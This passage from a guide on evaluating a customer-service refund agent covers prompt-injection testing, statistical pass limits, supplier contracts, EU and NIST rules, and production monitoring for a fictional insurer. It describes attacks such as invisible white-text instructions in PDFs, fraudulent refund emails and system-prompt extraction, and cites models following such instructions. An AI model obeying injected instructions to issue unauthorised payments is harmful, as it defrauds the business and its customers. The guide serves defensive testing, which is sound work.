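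This calculation works only if the controls stop attacks that fool the model about as often as they stop other attacks, which may not be the case. A well-written claim for a plausible overpayment could fool both the model and the employee who reviews it. White text in a PDF is another risk, because software can extract it but a person looking at the invoice won't see it. In Wang and Zhang's small pilot, DeepSeek followed such invisible instructions every time.

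The insurer's daily limit on total refunds needs a separate test because it reduces the loss from successful attacks, not the number of scenarios in which an attack works. The testers can take an attack email that has already worked, send it from 500 fictional customers, and check that payments stop at the limit.

### Designing for a model that will fail

OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. Designers who assume this have to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Coker reports that OWASP's August 2026 list also moves "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. An agent has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools and limiting what each tool can do.

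The insurer's refund tool, for example, should not also be able to change a customer's bank details. OWASP recommends quotas on requests from a single source to control costs. A quota on emails would also give an attacker fewer attempts.

If a system were safe even when its model obeyed every attacker, the choice of model would hardly matter for security. Anthropic's browser results give this some support, because the same safeguards almost eliminated a 34-fold difference between models. The insurer's controls also narrowed the gap between A and C from 22 percentage points to two.

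But few useful agents can be restricted that much. The refund agent has to be able to make payments in response to strangers' emails, so some fraudulent payments will always look legitimate. It is also hard to write a rule that stops an agent from giving a customer false information about their cover.

Controls can also weaken over time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't show that users were wrong to approve them. A weaker model would give the insurer's reviewers more fraudulent requests to catch. If tired reviewers approved 30 percent of those requests instead of 12 percent, A would allow about five unauthorised refunds in 200 scenarios and C would allow 18.

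In Wang and Zhang's system, attack success rates ranged from zero to 53 percent depending on the model. They conclude that prompt injection is a problem of system design rather than model capability, but one of their main recommendations is to have a resistant model write everything that goes into shared memory, which requires choosing a model for its resistance.

The evidence supports setting up the controls first, because they help with every candidate and keep working if the provider changes the model. The choice of model matters most for harm the controls can't prevent.

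## Choosing a model, stating what the tests support, and testing again

Before testing, the insurer decided that a configuration had to complete at least 85 percent of legitimate tasks and allow unauthorised refunds in no more than four of 200 scenarios. Model C misses both requirements. It completed 81 percent of the 500 ordinary emails, with a 95 percent interval of about 77 to 84 percent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. It also allowed unauthorised refunds in six scenarios, even with the refund limits and approvals in place. A allowed them in two scenarios and B in four, so both pass. (All the insurer's figures are invented.)

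### A candidate on the borderline

B passes, but one more failure would have made it fail. The insurer uses a one-sided upper 95 percent bound because it is only concerned that the true failure rate may be too high. That bound is 3.1 percent for A and 4.5 percent for B. Many statistics programs instead print a two-sided interval, which ends at about 3.6 percent for A and 5.04 percent for B, so B would narrowly fail a 5 percent limit. Both conventions are acceptable, so it helps that the insurer had already written its limit as a number of failures.

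Under either convention, the test does not show that B is worse than A. Even if A's two failures were among B's four, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.5. B might also fail if tested again. Even with a true failure rate of 2 percent, it would have only a 63 percent chance of passing.

If the insurer had used the two-sided interval, it could have rejected B or looked for a good reason to reconsider. More testing would give a more precise estimate, but the insurer would have to fix the number of extra scenarios in advance and include the old results. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5 percent has about a 2.6 percent chance of passing one test of 200 scenarios. If the insurer ran up to five such tests and discarded the failed ones, that configuration would have about a 12.5 percent chance of passing at least once.

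Tighter controls would reduce the risk itself. The insurer could extend its filter to saved notes, or ask staff to approve refunds above £20 instead of £50. Either change would require a new test, and the lower approval limit would also take more staff time.

Revising the tolerance takes the least work, but it is also the easiest option to abuse because each small increase seems negligible. With 300 attackers a year, raising the limit from 5 to 5.04 percent allows only about £24 more in improper refunds, and someone could then make the same argument for 5.08 percent, and so on. The insurer should raise the limit only if it has learned something new about its losses, and it should apply the new limit to every candidate.

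### Combining security with everything else

The insurer sets minimum requirements and then ranks the models that pass. The main fault of this method is that it treats a tiny difference at the threshold as decisive but ignores large differences above it. A weighted score avoids this by counting every improvement, but it also lets good results on mild harms offset a serious failure, as in this invented example.

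| Attacks resisted | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to provoke insults | 99% | 86% |
| Attempts to get help with unrelated tasks | 98% | 85% |
| Attempts to reveal the system prompt | 97% | 84% |
| Attempts to obtain fraudulent refunds | 60% | 96% |
| Average | 88.5% | 87.75% |

X has the higher average score, although it pays fraudsters ten times as often as Y. Doubling the weight on refunds puts Y ahead, by 89.4 to 82.8. But then adding three additional mild categories with similar results would restore X's original lead. A buyer who uses a weighted score therefore needs a separate limit for each serious harm.

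Expected loss measures different outcomes in the same unit. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) describes risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The insurer can multiply likelihood by harm for each outcome and add the results to its other costs. It expects 300 attackers and 20,000 emails a year, and having a person deal with an email that the agent can't handle costs £4.

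| Yearly cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds, at £200 each | £600 | £1,200 | £1,800 |
| Emails passed to staff | £6,400 | £4,800 | £15,200 |
| Running the model | £12,000 | £15,000 | £14,000 |
| Total | £19,000 | £21,000 | £31,000 |

The insurer chooses A, mainly because it costs less to run. A would still be slightly cheaper if its true failure rate were 3.1 percent, its upper bound, and B's were 2 percent. Latency hardly matters here, because customers won't notice whether an email takes 15 seconds or 40. It would matter for a telephone assistant, where the buyer might be tempted to turn off reasoning after the tests. Cisco's results for Grok are a good reason to measure speed and security with the same settings.

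Expected loss is a poor guide to rare and very costly events. Suppose 200 attempts to obtain another customer's record all fail, and a leak would cost £50,000. The true success rate could still be between zero and about 1.5 percent, so the expected cost of leaks from 300 attackers could be between zero and £225,000. That range is much larger than any other figure in the table. The insurer therefore relies on limiting which records the agent can open to prevent leaks, and compares expected costs only for the remaining risks.

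### Choosing none of them

Without the limits and approvals, A would have failed in 16 scenarios and the other two models in more, so the insurer would have had to reject all three. A company that cannot add such controls may therefore have no acceptable candidate. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's risk management framework, organisations decide whether to deploy a system at all and consider workable alternatives that don't use AI.

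The insurer's planned alternative is an agent that only drafts refunds for staff to approve. At £1.50 to check each draft, this would cost about £42,000 a year including the model. That is more than twice the cost of letting A issue refunds, but less than the £80,000 needed for staff to answer every email themselves. The insurer could also use an online form for overpayments, with ordinary software to check each claim against the payment records. Claimants would then have no language model to fool, though customers with complicated complaints would still need a person.

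### Stating the result

The decision will probably outlive the team's memory of the tests, so the insurer writes down exactly what it found:

> From 11 to 22 January, we tested the refund agent with model A. We used the dated version and settings in the attached record, system prompt 14, both filters, and the refund limits and approvals. We tried 200 attack scenarios written by our testers, with up to ten attempts at each. We applied a rule to the payment log and found unauthorised refunds in two scenarios (1 percent). The upper 95 percent bound on this rate is 3.1 percent if the scenarios are independent. We did not test emails in languages other than English, attackers who make more than ten attempts, or dishonest staff.

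People will want to shorten this. The following versions all go beyond the evidence.

| Overclaim | What the evidence supports | What the overclaim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "The model passed the scan, therefore it is secure." | None of the scanner's 300 stored attacks succeeded when we tried each one once. | Attackers will use only those attacks and try each only once, and the judge missed nothing. |
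| "A is twice as safe as B." | A failed in two of the 200 scenarios and B in four, which is too small a difference to rank them. | The ratio in this sample is the ratio of the true rates. |
| "The agent will pay 1 percent of fraudsters." | The agent paid in 1 percent of our scenarios, within ten attempts. | Real fraudsters resemble the testers in skill, patience and choice of attack. |

Published reports include some good examples of these statements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls FAR.AI's ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and discloses that the team held back some attacks. Cisco describes its study as a snapshot and warns that its success rates do not estimate how often real-world incidents occur.

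The title of Cisco's report is less careful, saying that frontier closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. That is a fair word for Grok without reasoning or Gemini 3 Pro, but not for the eight of the 15 models that had attack success rates of 16.2 percent or lower in conversations. A reader who sees only the title will miss both this difference and the disclaimers.

### What to ask of suppliers

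The insurer's result applies to one version of A, so the insurer asks the provider for a fixed, dated version that will remain available for at least a year. It also wants 60 days' notice before that version or the provider's filters change, with both the old and new configurations available during that time. The provider's promise needs to cover the filters as well as the model, because the provider could change a filter without changing the model's version number.

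The contract should allow security testing. Otherwise, the provider's abuse monitoring might close the insurer's account halfway through a test. The contract should also forbid the provider from training on the test emails, so that the insurer can use them again.

The insurer asks the provider to report within 72 hours any security failure that could affect the agent, and to preserve the relevant logs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop where more than 400 participants stressed that responders need useful evidence and clear responsibilities across vendors. The insurer should settle who keeps which logs before it needs them.

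Cisco wants providers to document how settings such as reasoning, temperature and filter levels affect security. It also suggests that buyers ask for both single-prompt and conversation results, or commission their own conversation tests if the supplier has none. Results by type of attack would also help. In Cisco's study, average success rates for the five main conversation strategies ranged from 20 to 30 percent, but within each strategy the best and worst models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

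A small insurer may get only the provider's standard terms. It can partly make up for this by sending the same short set of practice emails every week and looking for sudden changes in the replies.

### What a score proves to a buyer or an auditor

A score is more useful for ruling a model out than for approving it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, lists attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand with only the defences that other developers already run. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard when buying AI. A model that fails can be broken by attacks that competitors already stop, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The standard would be of little use to the insurer, because it covers help with weapons and cyberattacks but not fraudulent refunds.

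A buyer can also use a score as an acceptance test and withhold payment until a named configuration meets an agreed limit. Because suppliers can prepare for a public test, it is safer to agree on the method and the limit but keep the test cases private. The contract must also state who pays for a fraudulent refund, since the score doesn't determine that.

A test score alone doesn't prove compliance with European law either. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, many of the duties for these systems, including those for AI used in credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027. The article, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to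 change what the system does. Providers have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

Article 15 requires resilience but leaves open how a company should demonstrate it, although the Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks. Cisco's claim that the article calls for adversarial testing therefore goes further than the text. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A company that can show only one good score would be taking a risk, since the article also calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks.

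The refund agent may not be high-risk. The law firm William Fry explains that the category can include AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and an agent that only pays refunds does neither. But a system with several functions counts as high-risk if any one of them is, so letting the agent quote health insurance premiums could make it high-risk. This reading is based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so the insurer should check the final version if it serves customers in the EU.

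In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. It asks organisations to evaluate security and resilience, test under conditions similar to real use, and document the risks they cannot measure. One item says that a system should be "demonstrated to be safe" and compares its remaining risk with the organisation's own tolerance. NIST doesn't prescribe that tolerance, so the item sets no universal pass mark. NIST also warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics. It is revising the 2023 framework, so auditors may soon use different wording.

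A version for financial companies is more detailed. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes its 230 voluntary controls, which a partnership led by the US Treasury published in February 2026. The controls apply to insurers, and one concerns how a company evaluates and selects other companies' AI. An accompanying guide gives examples of "effective evidence" for each control. The insurer's logs, written rule and record of who accepted the remaining risk would probably be more useful to an auditor than A's 1 percent.

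### When to test again

NIST's framework calls for testing before deployment and regularly during operation. The insurer schedules a routine test every three months and lists the events that require one sooner.

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or its filters | The full test, on the old and new configurations |
| The insurer changes the system prompt or its own filter | The full test, including harmless emails |
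| The agent gets a new tool or permission | New scenarios for that tool, then the full test |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | New cases that use it |
| The agent pays an improper refund | The email that worked, and variations on it |

The full test has a fixed set of scenarios and a fresh set. The fixed set lets the insurer compare results over time and see whether an old weakness has returned, but a good result will mean less after a year of adjusting prompts and filters to pass the same scenarios. The fresh set is meant to find new weaknesses, but its failure rate may rise only because the testers wrote better attacks. To tell whether the attacks improved or the configuration got worse, the insurer can run the fresh set on both the old and new configurations.

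Suppose a new version of A allows unauthorised refunds in seven of the 200 fixed scenarios. The old version failed in two, one of which is among those seven. The versions therefore differ on seven scenarios, with only the new version failing in six and only the old version failing in one, which gives a McNemar p-value of 0.125. The insurer can't be confident that A has become more vulnerable, but seven failures exceed the limit of four, so it keeps the old version while it investigates.

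The insurer should also count refund requests before the payment controls act on them. Those controls stop most of the model's mistakes, so they can hide a decline in the model for a long time. If A requested refunds in 40 scenarios instead of 16, the number of refunds that got through might rise only from two to about five.

### Cisco's thresholds and sample size

One of the two numerical triggers Cisco suggests for review is a rise of more than 3 percentage points in the success rate for any of the three worst attack procedures or three worst content types. That threshold is based on a 2.11-point margin of error, which applies to a single rate from 2,006 prompts. The margin on the difference between two unrelated samples of that size is about 2.98 points (2.11 × √2), and it is wider for a single procedure.

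The next table assumes that the true success rate is 30 percent, close to what Cisco found for its Soft Paraphrase attacks, and that the samples for the two releases are unrelated.

| Prompts per release | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | Chance of catching a real 6-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 67% |
| 200 | 26% | 74% |
| 500 | 15% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 98% |

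With 200 prompts for each of the six checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 83 percent if the checks were independent. They overlap, so the real chance would be lower, and using the same prompts for both releases would lower it further. Even so, a team that kept seeing false alarms might start to ignore them. A true rise of exactly 3 points would trigger a review only about half the time, no matter how many prompts the team used.

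The same threshold is too loose for the insurer. A rise in A's failure rate from 1 percent to 4 percent would not exceed it, but eight failures in 200 is twice the insurer's limit. The insurer therefore uses its own limit and looks more closely whenever a new type of failure appears.

Cisco's other trigger, a gap of more than 15 points between a model's single-prompt and conversation rates, flags eight of the 15 models. On average, Cisco made about 466 conversation attacks on each model, in about 97 conversations. If results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 18.8-point gap for GPT-5.2 has an interval of roughly 14 to 24 points, so the true gap might be below 15. SC Media reports rates of 3.6 and 16.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. That gap of about 12.6 points has an interval of roughly 8 to 17, so the true gap might be above 15.

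The bigger problem is that the size of the gap doesn't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Nova 2 Lite exceeds the threshold despite having the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models, while a model that failed 60 percent of the time in both tests would have no gap. A large gap is a good reason to find out why the test results differ, but the insurer needs a limit on the conversation rate itself.

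### Watching the agent in production

Real customers and attackers will send emails that nobody thought to test, so the insurer tracks the number and value of refunds, the emails its filters block, and groups of similar messages from different addresses. It also records complaints from customers who say the agent wrongly refused them, because a filter that becomes too strict will make the fraud figures look better.

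Random checks alone would probably miss the fraud. If the agent pays 8,000 refunds a year and three are improper, checking 5 percent of them at random gives about a 14 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. The insurer therefore also checks refunds with warning signs, such as a claim that closely resembles several others. Some fraud may still have got through even if these checks find nothing.

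MeriTalk reports that workshop participants expected some automated attacks to move faster than people could respond. The insurer's software therefore stops all payments when refunds reach the daily limit. The agent can only draft refunds until a member of staff has investigated. Under NIST's framework, organisations also plan how to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly and what to do if a supplier's system fails. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make high-risk systems robust.

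B is the fallback if A's provider has an outage or withdraws the tested version. The insurer has already tested B in the application, but must retest it whenever it changes the agent's prompt, tools or filters. It must also make sure that attackers can't benefit from the switch, for example by flooding the agent with emails until A stops responding and then using an attack that works only on B. If an attack has worked on A, the insurer tries it on B before switching, because many attacks work on more than one model. Until it knows the result, it leaves the agent in draft mode.
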